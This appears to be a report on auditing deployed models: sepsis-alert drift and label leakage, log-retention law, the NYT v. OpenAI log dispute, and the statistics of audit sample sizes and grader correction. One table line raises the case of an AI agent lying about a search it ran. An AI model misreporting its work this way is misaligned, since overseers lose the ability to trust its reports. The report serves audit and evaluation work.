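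The two tests defined sepsis differently, so the fall from Epic's figures does not measure drift. Epic used billing codes and dated the onset of sepsis to the moment a clinician intervened. Wong, Otles and colleagues used clinical criteria closer to those of federal health agencies. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis was not wrong but its definition was imprecise and less meaningful to patients, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

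The definition of the outcome plays the same role here as the grader in a language model test. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that AUROCs ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 in outside tests of Epic's original model. Some of that variation comes from differences in how researchers defined sepsis and which scores they counted.

### More alerts at the start of the pandemic

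*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compares the number of alerts from the model before and after each hospital's first COVID-19 case. Three weeks before that case, the hospitals together had 10,159 patients and 953 alerts a day. Three weeks afterward, they had 6,634 patients and 1,363 alerts a day. The number of alerts rose by 43%, and the share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%.

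Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which removed many low-risk patients and raised the share of remaining patients who triggered alerts, but this cannot explain the rise in the total number of alerts. Even if none of the 3,525 missing patients would have triggered an alert, their absence would have left the total at 953 a day. Because the model's formula was fixed, at least 410 alerts a day must have come from input drift, meaning a change in the patients or their records.

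The University of Michigan switched the alerts off in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 hospitalisation, because nurses reported getting too many alerts. Wong, Cao and colleagues did not measure accuracy, so it is unclear whether the model had got worse or the patients were sicker. Correct alerts could also have been a burden, since hospitals were short of resources and many had designed their sepsis procedures for bacterial infections.

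### Scores from before doctors acted

An alert helps little if the doctor has already started treatment. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested Epic's first sepsis model on 77,582 Michigan hospitalisations and varied only which of its scores they counted. They took an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that a clinician already suspected sepsis.

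| Scores counted | AUROC | Alerts that were right | Sepsis cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Only those that also came before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

In 84.8% of sepsis cases, a clinician placed one of these orders before the patient met the criteria. The model used antibiotics as an input, so its score could rise because a doctor had already recognised the problem. This is label leakage, in which the inputs contain information about the answer.

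Some of the drop occurs because less data is available early in a stay. Patients had a median of 22 orders at the first sign of treatment and 79 when they met the criteria. Kamran and colleagues therefore built a simple model that did not use doctors' orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, and that of Epic's model fell from 0.62 to 0.47, so the lack of early data probably explains much, but not all, of the fall.

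The method may also understate the model's performance because it uses each patient's highest score. It cuts off the records of most patients with sepsis within hours, while many other patients have days of scores and so more chances of a high one. This could push the AUROC below 0.5 even if the model had some skill.

### Version 2

In 2022, Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model that each health system can train on its own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 encounters at four health systems. Version 2 triggered the alerts, while version 1 scored the same patients in the background.

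The new version did better at every site. Its AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for version 1. When the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians showed signs of recognising sepsis, its AUROC was still 0.80 to 0.90. At thresholds that caught 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients the new version flagged had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for version 1.

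The threshold needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases was 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many cases or receive far too many alerts. The results leave out patients who met the sepsis criteria in their first hour without a blood count, because Epic considers the scores unreliable at that point. In Michigan, this excluded 30% of sepsis cases.

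In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested version 2 at Mass General Brigham, a health system in the north-eastern United States. The model scored patients in 198,494 encounters between March and August 2024, but clinicians did not see the scores. Its AUROC was 0.94, 0.89 or 0.85, depending on which of three common definitions of sepsis the researchers used. A hospital that changed its definition between audits could therefore mistake the resulting change in AUROC for drift. Dutta and colleagues checked performance weekly and detected no drift, but they covered only five and a half months, compared with nine years for Davis and colleagues.

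Dutta and colleagues conclude that the model did not get significantly worse when they counted only scores from before clinicians recognised sepsis. That holds for scores from before clinicians ordered blood cultures or antibiotics. But for scores from before the first lactate order, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 under Sepsis-3, the definition used to train the model. This exception matters because a lactate test was the most common first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis in the Michigan data. Another measure of accuracy, which depends on how common sepsis is among the patients, improved at the same time, so the mix of patients may have changed too.

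In August 2025, Epic told Wong, Currey and colleagues that more than 100 organisations still used version 1, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used version 2.

### Outcomes arrive late

An auditor can use a log of predictions to measure accuracy only once the outcomes are known. For predictions of death within 30 days, the auditor has to wait 30 days. Under Sepsis-3, organ damage can count if it appears up to 24 hours after the suspected infection, so a prediction that first looks like a false alarm may prove correct a day later.

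Auditors who use only completed hospital stays can underestimate the rate of sepsis, because patients with sepsis stay longer. In the data of Kamran and colleagues, about three-quarters of patients without sepsis had left within 149 hours of admission, but only a quarter of those with sepsis had left within 147. Sepsis would therefore account for roughly 1.7% of stays completed within about six days of admission, compared with 4.9% of the whole cohort. An auditor who compared that 1.7% with a correct forecast of 4.9% would wrongly conclude that the model overestimated risk almost threefold. Auditors can avoid this error by following each admission cohort for the same length of time before calculating anything.

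The recorded time of onset can be late too. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read accounts of eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset time. Dutta and colleagues found that the median warning came 3.4 hours before that onset at the threshold that best balanced missed cases and false alarms. An alert that an audit counts as early can therefore come too late to change a doctor's decision.

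### Alerts change the outcomes

A warning can prevent the event it predicts, which makes the model look less accurate. Suppose a model flags 100 of 1,000 patients, and without treatment 40 of those 100 and 20 of the other 900 would deteriorate. If nobody acts on the alerts, 40% of them turn out to be right, and the model catches 40 of 60 cases, or 67%. If doctors respond and prevent 20 of the 40 flagged cases, only 20% of the alerts appear right, and the model seems to catch 20 of the 40 cases that still occur, or 50%.

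Real alerts may have such effects. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, which combines 18 studies of mortality, links the introduction of alerts to a 19% lower risk of dying. This association does not prove that the alerts caused the reduction.

With sepsis, the bias can also go the other way. Under Sepsis-3, an infection counts as suspected when a doctor orders cultures and antibiotics, so a doctor who orders both in response to an alert helps to confirm the alert. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated version 2's accuracy. It could not have inflated version 1's in their comparison, because version 1 was running silently. They point out that the overall sepsis rate did not change significantly after the switch, which is reassuring, but which patients received the label could still have changed.

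They also say there is no standard solution. A silent trial avoids the problem only until the alerts go live. None of the four health systems in their study could have tested both versions silently, because all of them relied on the alerts for patient care. Counting only scores from before treatment removes some of the leakage, but the outcomes still depend on what doctors do next.

A hospital can estimate what would have happened without an alert by withholding a small share of alerts at random. In the example above, it might withhold 10 of the 100. About four of those patients would deteriorate, in line with the true rate of 40%, though ten patients are far too few for a precise estimate. Two of the four would have avoided harm if their doctors had seen the alert, so the method is hard to justify once good evidence shows that the alerts work.

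Another method uses the alerts that doctors did not act on. If doctors respond to 80% of alerts for a certain kind of patient, the auditor counts each untreated patient five times, so that the untreated patients also represent the treated ones. This requires records of everything that influenced the doctors' decisions. If doctors held back because a patient looked well, and nobody recorded that, the estimate of the risk without treatment will be too low.

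Automatic retraining can make the problem worse. A model retrained on the treated patients in the example would put the risk of deterioration for similar patients at only 20%. It might then stop flagging such patients, and they would not get the treatment that had lowered the risk.

### Rules for updates and monitoring

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, published final guidance on predetermined change control plans in December 2024. In such a plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make to an AI model, how it will develop and test them, and the benefits and risks it expects. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each one.

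A locked test set suits this kind of control, but it cannot reveal the drift that Davis and colleagues found, because a fixed formula gives the same predictions on the same 2003 records however much patients have changed since. To detect that drift, the hospital or manufacturer needs outcome data from new cohorts of patients.

On 30 September 2025, the FDA asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use. It asked which measures and data sources to use, and what should trigger a response when performance declines. The comment period closed on 1 December. The request was for discussion and imposed no duties. In January 2026, the FDA revised a separate guidance on which decision-support software it regulates as a device. That guidance does not settle how to monitor the software.

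Researchers mostly want local testing as well as central approval. Wong, Currey and colleagues advise each health system to validate version 2 on its own patients. An editorial published with the 2021 Michigan study warned that a model that works in one place or period may not work in another (reported in Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*). Van Calster and colleagues argue that no model is validated once and for all.

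Davis and colleagues argue that hospitals should update models whenever performance drifts quickly, not just once or twice a year. The 43% rise in alerts within six weeks during the pandemic supports their argument. Hospitals can count alerts every day without waiting for outcomes, and a sudden rise is a reason to investigate or, as in Michigan, to switch the alerts off. However, a model can drift while the count stays stable. In the example of the two risk groups, the model flags the same 200 patients in both years, and the hospital can tell only from their outcomes that the predicted risks have become twice as high as the real ones.

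## Laws on keeping and deleting deployment logs

Davis and colleagues could test their models on patients from nine later years because the hospitals had kept the records. Logs of AI use may not last nearly as long. When a ChatGPT user deletes a conversation, OpenAI normally erases it within 30 days. The European Union's AI Act sets a minimum of only six months for the logs of the systems it regulates most closely. Data-protection law also limits how long companies may keep personal data.

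### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act (2024) classes a system as high-risk mainly because of its use, for example in recruitment, credit scoring, exam grading or some police work. A general chatbot is not high-risk just because many people use it. The Act gives separate duties to the provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it, such as an employer. Four of the Act's articles concern logs and monitoring.

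- Article 12: The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The records must help people to spot risks and substantial changes and to monitor the system's operation.
- Article 19: The provider must keep the logs it controls for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months.
- Article 26: The deployer has the same duty for the logs it controls.
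- Article 72: The provider must collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, to check that it still meets the Act's requirements.

Under Article 21, a competent authority can also demand access to the provider's logs if it gives reasons. Independent researchers have no equivalent right.

The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them that July. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

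Six months is a short time to keep logs that will be audited. If audits are yearly, as under New York City's law on hiring tools, half the year's logs may be gone before the auditor sees them.

### What a lawful log may leave out

The Act sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems, such as police software that compares faces in a crowd with a database. The log must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, the input data that led to a match, and who verified the result. An auditor could use it to work out how many matches were wrong. But the log need not include faces that produced no match, so the auditor could not tell how many wanted people the system missed.

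For other high-risk systems, the provider has to work out which events to record. A log could satisfy Article 12 and still lack information that an auditor needs.

| Missing from the log | What the auditor cannot do |
|---|---|
| Full input, including earlier turns and files | Give the same case to another model, or judge the reply in context |
| Exact model version | Check whether the failure rate changed when the model did |
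| System prompt | Find a harmful edit, such as the one that hurt Claude's coding in April 2026 |
| Tool responses and the state of files | Tell whether an agent lied about a search or the search failed |

Other documents can fill some of the gaps. Providers must keep technical documentation, including the system's version, for ten years, so matching it against the dates in the log may show which version was in use. This does not help much if a hiring tool runs on another company's hosted model, because the tool's provider may not know when that model changed.

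A detailed log can also be hard to interpret. OpenAI said in 2025 that it had no documentation explaining all the fields in its conversation logs, according to a motion by the News Plaintiffs (2026), publishers led by The New York Times who are suing the company.

### Storage limitation and erasure

Conversation logs contain a lot of personal data about users and the people they mention. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company may keep personal data in identifiable form only as long as its purpose requires (storage limitation), and is restricted to the data it needs for that purpose (data minimisation). People can also ask a company to erase their data.

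Despite the right to erasure, a company may refuse to delete data if it needs the data to meet a legal obligation or defend a legal claim, or if deletion would seriously impair research or statistics. A user may therefore be unable to make a provider delete a log that the AI Act requires it to keep. But the Act's six-month minimum does not apply where data-protection law provides otherwise, and after six months the provider needs another reason to keep the data. It is unclear whether a company's own safety audits would qualify as research or statistics.

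A provider can most easily satisfy both laws by recording few details and deleting them after six months, but auditors want more detail, kept for longer. Truly anonymous data falls outside the GDPR, but conversations are hard to anonymise. A user who mentions an illness, an employer and a small town may be identifiable without a name.

### The order to keep ChatGPT conversations

The Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, alleging that they infringed its copyright by using millions of its articles. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Balks at Order to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT Logs*, the publishers wanted ChatGPT's logs to study how it used news content and how often it attributed false statements to them. They needed a representative sample of the logs to measure how often these false attributions occurred.

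In January 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to order OpenAI to keep everything. She asked instead whether it could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted, but OpenAI did not commit to either. On 13 May, she ordered the company to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", even where a user had requested deletion or a privacy law required it (*In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, Wang, 2025).

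The next day, OpenAI (2025) objected that the order made it disregard its legal and contractual commitments to hundreds of millions of people. Wang denied the company's request to reconsider on 16 May, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 26 June.

The order never covered all use. According to OpenAI's public account of the dispute, *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (Lightcap, 2025), it applied to the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and to most traffic from outside software, but not to the Enterprise and Edu versions. Some business customers also have zero-retention agreements, under which OpenAI never logs their prompts or the replies, so it had no logs of theirs to preserve.

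The two sides agreed to end the duty as of 26 September 2025, and Wang approved the terms on 9 October in the *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). OpenAI had to keep what it had already set aside, except for requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to keep preserving logs from accounts linked to websites the publishers had listed, most of them news sites.

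OpenAI says it may use the remaining data only to meet legal obligations, so safety auditors cannot work with it. The data would also be a poor basis for estimating failure rates, because the stored data from before 26 September no longer has to include European use, and the data OpenAI has had to add since then comes from accounts that the publishers chose.

### The dispute over 20 million conversations

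The publishers had asked for a sample of 120 million conversations from December 2022 to November 2024. They accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million as a first step, but OpenAI then declined to hand over all 20 million. It proposed instead to search the sample itself and produce conversations from the results. The publishers could have found examples in that selection but could not have worked out how common they were in the sample, because they would not have seen the conversations that the search left out.

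Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million de-identified conversations in November 2025. Stein affirmed her decision on 5 January 2026, finding that she had weighed privacy sufficiently, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026).

By then OpenAI had delivered a version in which an AI tool had made more than 19 billion redactions, about a thousand per conversation. At a hearing on 15 January, Wang called the data "unusable". OpenAI supplied a less redacted version a week later, shortly before the deadline for gathering evidence, but the publishers say that it still hid many of their names and web domains. An auditor cannot count the false statements that ChatGPT attributes to a newspaper if the newspaper's name is missing.

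In March, Wang also ordered OpenAI to hand over 88 million older logs from before it introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT reproducing protected text (Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026)). Later logs don't reliably show how often ChatGPT reproduced such text without the filter. OpenAI had argued that its copies of the older logs were incomplete and unrepresentative.

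On 9 July 2026 the publishers asked for sanctions, alleging that OpenAI kept deleting logs after the May 2025 order and spoiled the sample. According to the News Plaintiffs, OpenAI replaced more than a million of the selected conversations because it had deleted the originals, and another 731,402 because of a processing error. They put the total at 10% of the sample, or over two million, but the two figures they give add up to about 1.7 million, or 8.7%. They also say the replacements left too few conversations in which ChatGPT had looked up news online. The public version of the motion redacts the numbers behind this claim, so outsiders cannot check it.

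The motion also includes the claim that OpenAI took no steps to comply with the preservation order. This seems inconsistent with the October 2025 agreement, in which both sides refer to separate data tables that OpenAI had created in response to the order. OpenAI may still have failed to preserve other logs. In February 2026 Wang said there was an "ongoing issue" about whether and how the company had complied.

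OpenAI accused the publishers of trying to "rewrite history" and avoid proving their case (MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026)). In September, the US Justice Department backed OpenAI's argument that copyright law permits training on such articles (ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Backs OpenAI In New York Times' Copyright Case* (2026)). Later that month, Stein was considering motions for summary judgment, which would decide some or all of the case without a trial (Yeni Şafak's *Microsoft staff warned of 'astonishing theft' in OpenAI training*).

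### How deletion changes the failure rate

When Stein upheld the preservation order, he called it a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete chats because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025)). Nobody has published data on how often this happens. But if people delete failures more often than ordinary conversations, the failure rate in a stored log will fall without any change in the system.

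Suppose an auditor freezes a cohort of 10,000 conversations, of which 100 are failures. Each month, users delete 1% of the remaining ordinary conversations and 3% of the remaining failures. After *t* months, the apparent failure rate is

100 × 0.97^*t* / (100 × 0.97^*t* + 9,900 × 0.99^*t*)

| Age of the cohort | Failures left | Ordinary conversations left | Apparent failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
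| New | 100 | 9,900 | 1.00% |
| 6 months | 83 | 9,321 | 0.89% |
| 12 months | 69 | 8,775 | 0.78% |
| 24 months | 48 | 7,778 | 0.62% |

If users deleted 3% of both kinds each month, the cohort would shrink by about half in two years and the rate would stay at 1%. The amount of data lost is therefore a poor guide to the size of the error.

The direction of the error depends on the comparison. An auditor who grades this cohort now and again in two years will think that failures have fallen by nearly two-fifths. An auditor who compares the two-year-old cohort with a new one from the same unchanged system will find failure rates of 0.62% in the old conversations and 1.00% in the new ones, so the system will appear to have become over 60% worse. If an auditor uses the old cohort to test a new model, the result may be too favourable, because many of the requests that cause failures are no longer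 in it.

Replacing deleted conversations restores the sample's size but not its composition. If a sample of 20 million conversations has a failure rate of 1%, and a million conversations with a failure rate of 3% are deleted, the remaining 19 million have a rate of 0.89%. Adding a million replacements drawn at random from similar surviving conversations would leave the rate at about 0.89%.

Grading every cohort at the same age, say 30 days after collection, makes the cohorts comparable as long as users' deletion habits don't change. A better method is to grade conversations on arrival and keep the totals. In the example, the auditor would know that 48 of the original 100 failures survive, and could recover the 1% rate by counting each surviving failure about 2.1 times and each surviving ordinary conversation about 1.3 times. This method assumes that the surviving failures resemble the deleted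 ones, which may not be true if people delete the most embarrassing or incriminating chats soonest.

Without those totals, the auditor can only conclude that the original failure rate was between 0.5% and 22%. It was 0.5% if none of the roughly 2,174 conversations missing after 24 months were failures, and 22% if all of them were.

If a party destroyed electronic records to keep them from its opponent, a US judge may presume that the records were unfavourable to that party. The publishers want the court to go further and find that the logs would have shown "substantial and systematic" copying. Such a finding could settle the question for the trial, but an auditor still would not know how often ChatGPT copied anything.

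### Other ways to keep evidence

A de-identified sample lets auditors read and regrade individual conversations, but redaction can remove the detail they want to measure. It can also break the link between one person's conversations, in which case auditors would miss harms that build up over several of them, such as growing emotional dependence on a chatbot.

Public sets of chat logs such as WildChat avoid much of the legal difficulty because the users consented to publication. But people who know that strangers may read their chats may avoid sensitive subjects, and the collection becomes outdated. If a participant later withdraws consent, the publisher can delete its own copy but not copies others have downloaded.

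With secure access, the company keeps the data and auditors examine it under supervision. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that independent auditors see confidential material this way, and that only a few people on site see the most sensitive parts. Such access is still uncommon. Vadlamani and colleagues note that regulators may be able to review logs, while outside researchers typically have to test a system through its inputs and outputs.

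Contracts can prevent even paying customers from testing an AI product. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) describes an AI company's licence that would have barred a law school from any "test or review" of the product. The school got the restriction removed in last-minute negotiations. US federal agencies have more protection, because government policy directs them to monitor their AI systems and not to sign contracts that prevent testing.

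The Times case also shows how secure access can go wrong. From 2024, the publishers had to inspect OpenAI's training data on the company's laptops in a room in San Francisco. They reported nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week, and said that OpenAI engineers later erased the publishers' programs and search results from one of the machines. This is the publishers' account, and it concerns training data rather than logs, but an auditor who inspects logs on a company's equipment runs the same risks. Other researchers usually cannot repeat the auditor's work, and the auditor cannot repeat it after the company deletes the data.

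The cheapest option is to store summaries and delete the conversations. A monthly table might give the number of conversations in each category and the number that the grader flagged. It takes up almost no space and may contain no personal data, but nobody can regrade it. Suppose a developer stores the fact that 122 of 10,000 conversations were flagged. If auditors later learn that the grader caught 90% of failures and wrongly flagged 0.5% of acceptable replies, they can correct the total:

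(1.22% − 0.50%) / (90% − 0.50%) ≈ 0.80%

They cannot do this if the definition of a failure changes. If the developer later counts flattery as a failure, the old table does not show how many of the other 9,878 replies were flattering. The hospital researchers were able to compare several definitions of sepsis because they still had the patients' records.

Brundage and colleagues suggest that an AI system could summarise or analyse data that is too sensitive to share. Auditors could ask new questions for as long as the data exists, but they would have to trust the system that answers them. A compromise is to keep a small random sample of conversations in full and only summaries of the rest. The full records would include the model version, system prompt and tool responses, and would be kept under tight security. Auditors could regrade the sampled conversations, though the sample will contain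 few rare failures.

### When operational records count as evidence

Companies keep many records because regulators want to know about incidents, and people then use these records to compare systems. In *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) examine three sources of data on self-driving cars and argue that such comparisons are valid only if the records fit the claim.

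California long required companies testing self-driving cars to report disengagements, when the automated system stopped driving or a person took over. The companies chose their own routes and vehicles and reported in different ways, so a low disengagement rate could result from either a safer car or easier roads. The state has since changed its reporting rules, which also makes comparisons over time harder.

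A federal order requires companies to report certain crashes. The reports may be incomplete or duplicated, and companies differ in how much they learn about crashes. The reports also don't include the distance driven. If one company has 30 crashes in 10 million miles and another has 10 crashes in 2 million, the first has three times as many crashes but a lower rate, at 3 per million miles compared with 5.

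The third source is a study of 7.14 million miles driven by Waymo's cars without a human driver, which compared their crashes with estimates for human drivers. Lin and colleagues consider this stronger evidence because it accounts for distance driven. But the result depends on whether the human estimates come from similar roads and conditions, and Waymo was involved in the study. Outsiders lack the detailed mileage data that made the comparison possible.

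From these cases Lin and colleagues derive five ways in which records can fail to support a claim:

- The recorded event is not the quality of interest, as when a disengagement stands in for danger.
- Nobody knows how many opportunities there were for the event to occur.
- The records come from different conditions from those in the claim.
- The way people define, log or lose events affects the count.
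- The organisation that controls the data also chooses the comparison, and others cannot check it.

Under one proposal, evaluators would write an "evaluation contract" that states a claim and then what the records must contain to support it. They would have to write it before deployment, because a company cannot later recover details it never logged.

The publishers' position in the Times case follows similar reasoning. They want to use the 20 million conversations as examples of how ChatGPT handles their articles, but not as a representative sample. A single conversation in which ChatGPT copies an article proves that copying happened, whatever OpenAI deleted, but a low rate of copying in the surviving logs is much weaker evidence that copying was rare. The publishers also benefit from this distinction, since it would let them use the sample while barring OpenAI from doing so.

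*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* is a position paper with no new measurements. Its detailed examples all come from driving, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the contract may not transfer fully to other fields. They also do not say how large a mismatch an evaluator can tolerate. A log with unequal deletion would fail their fourth test whether the error was 0.01 or 0.4 percentage points, so an auditor would still have to estimate the error before deciding whether to use the log.

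## Sample sizes, labels and running costs

Even with a complete log, an auditor has to decide how many cases to test and how many results to have people check. Suppose a developer claims that an update has cut a system's failure rate from 2.0% to 1.5%. The auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall of that size (80% power) and accepts a 5% risk of reporting a change when there is none. The number of cases needed depends on whether the auditor draws new cases or reruns old ones.

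### Three designs for one audit

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends giving two models the same questions and analysing the difference on each question, which is called a paired comparison. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives a formula for the number of cases. Extended to samples that only partly overlap, it is

cases per wave = 7.85 × *V* / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

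*V* = *p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂) − 2*f*(*b* − *p*₁*p*₂)

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the failure rates before and after the update, *f* is the share of cases that appear in both waves, and *b* is the share of cases that both versions fail. The factor 7.85 comes from the chosen power and error risk.

Suppose 1.0% of cases fail only before the update and 0.5% fail only after it. Then another 1.0% must fail both times, so *b* is 0.01.

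| Design | *f* | *V* | Cases per wave | New cases for the second wave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two independent fresh samples | 0 | 0.03438 | 10,800 | 10,800 |
| Same cases rerun | 1 | 0.01498 | 4,700 | 0 |
| Half the cases carried over | 0.5 | 0.02468 | 7,700 | 3,900 |

Rerunning helps because some requests are hard for both versions. One fresh sample may contain more of these than another by chance, but in a rerun both versions get the same ones. In Kotawala's data from a public leaderboard, independent samples needed a median of 2.15 times as many cases as paired comparisons. Here they need 2.3 times as many.

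The number of cases a rerun saves depends on how often the two versions fail the same ones. If they never failed the same case, a rerun would need about 11,000 cases, slightly more than a fresh sample. The auditor has to guess the overlap in advance, and a pilot with 1,000 cases would show only about 15 on which the versions differ.

Kotawala also warns that three common sample-size tools are easy to misuse. They give the number of cases needed for one of two independent samples, and users may try to adjust it for pairing by multiplying by one minus the correlation, which gives about half the correct number. In this example, the auditor would use 2,300 cases instead of 4,700 and have only about a 50% chance of detecting the improvement.

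A rerun gives extra precision only for the old mix of cases. If the 4,700 cases come from 2025, the rerun precisely estimates how the update changed failures on 2025 requests. To estimate today's failure rate, the auditor needs cases from today, and 3,900 of them would be enough to estimate a rate of 1.5% to within about 0.4 percentage points.

The formula also does not cover changes in the test set-up. According to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, Epoch AI found that switching scaffolds changed GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 percentage points. That is far larger than the half-point change the auditor is looking for.

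The formula also assumes that cases are independent, but ten paraphrases of one question carry less information than ten separate questions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) therefore treats all paraphrases of a question as one unit. It also cites a 2026 finding by Messing that typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. An auditor would need about 2.8 times as many cases to make up for a standard error that is 40% too small.

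The auditor can also gain precision by having each version answer every case several times. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that variation between a model's answers to the same question typically adds more noise than the choice of questions. If this variation accounts for three-quarters of *V* in the rerun, collecting four answers per case would reduce the number of cases needed from 4,700 to about 2,100, but each version would have to give about 8,200 answers. This is worthwhile if good cases cost much more than answers.

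### Rotating samples

The Current Population Survey, the US government's monthly survey of employment, has used partly overlapping samples for decades. Each household is in the survey for four months, out for eight, and back in for another four. Three-quarters of the sample is therefore the same from one month to the next, and half is the same as a year earlier. The eight-month break makes the yearly comparison precise without keeping households in the survey for a whole year.

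An auditor could do the same with test cases by replacing a quarter of them every three months. Each case would stay for four waves, so neighbouring waves would share three-quarters of their cases, and comparing them would take about 6,200 cases per wave in the example. Waves a year apart would share no cases, so comparing them would take 10,800 per wave. If the yearly comparison matters most, the auditor should set some cases aside and bring them back later.

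The auditor should report the results on shared and new cases separately, to distinguish changes in the system from changes in its use. Rotation also limits the time in which each case could leak into training data.

### When failures are rare

An audit that finds no failures can only put an upper limit on the failure rate. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* random cases is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives an upper bound of about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 3,000 cases without a failure, an auditor can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%. To show with the same confidence that a behaviour occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, the auditor would need about 600,000 messages without a case.

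The bound is valid only if the cases are a random sample of the use in question, so it does not apply to a set of past failures. It also requires the grader to catch every failure. If the grader catches only half, the bound doubles to 6/*n*. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a method by Feng and colleagues that accounts for such errors when certifying that a failure rate is below a limit.

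With a filter that finds likely failures, the auditor can label more of the suspicious cases and correct for this afterwards. Suppose the filter picks out 2% of conversations, of which 20% are failures, while the failure rate in the other 98% is 0.1%. The auditor labels some conversations from each group and calculates

overall rate = 0.02 × rate in the suspicious group + 0.98 × rate in the rest

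which is about 0.5%. The table shows the standard error of this estimate for three ways of dividing 2,000 labels.

| Labels in the suspicious group | Labels in the rest | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 40, as in a random sample | 1,960 | 0.14 |
| 400 | 1,600 | 0.09 |
| 1,800 | 200 | 0.22 |

Targeting helps in the second row, but an auditor who spends nearly all the labels on suspicious conversations gets a worse estimate than a random sample would give. When only 200 labels are left for the other conversations, each failure found among them adds half a percentage point to the estimated rate. Targeted sampling therefore works best when the filter catches most failures and the auditor still checks many of the conversations it passes.

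### Correcting a cheap grader

An AI grader can label every conversation in a log, but some labels will be wrong. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, correct the total with a small random sample that people label too:

corrected rate = grader's rate on all logs − (grader's rate on the sample − people's rate on the sample)

Suppose the grader flags 1.2% of a million logs as failures. On the labelled sample, it flags 1.3% while people find failures in 0.9%, so it overstates the rate by 0.4 percentage points. Subtracting this from 1.2% gives a corrected rate of 0.8%. This is lower than the 0.9% that people found because the grader flagged a slightly larger share of the sample than of the full set of logs, which suggests that failures were slightly more common in the sample.

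The margin of error depends mainly on how often the grader and people disagree about individual conversations. Suppose that, out of 2,000 labelled conversations, the grader flags 26 as failures, people flag 18, and both flag the same 16.

| Method | Estimate | 95% margin of error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 0.90% | ±0.41 |
| Full correction | 0.80% | ±0.34 |
| Correction with the grader's rates multiplied by 0.6 | 0.84% | ±0.28 |

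*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes the variant used in the last row, in which the auditor gives a less reliable grader less weight. With a well-chosen weight, the result is at least as precise as human labels alone. The full correction does not guarantee this, and its margin would be wider than that of the human labels if the grader and people disagreed on 20 conversations instead of 12.

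Lee and colleagues correct for the grader's sensitivity and specificity instead. With the same figures, their method gives 0.79%. One advantage is that it remains valid if the failure rate changes after people have labelled the sample, as long as the grader's two error rates stay the same. An auditor could then reuse old labels.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that reusing one set of labels to compare two models can be misleading, because a grader may make more mistakes on one model's answers than on the other's. In a test with biology questions, reusing the labels produced a confident result in the wrong direction.

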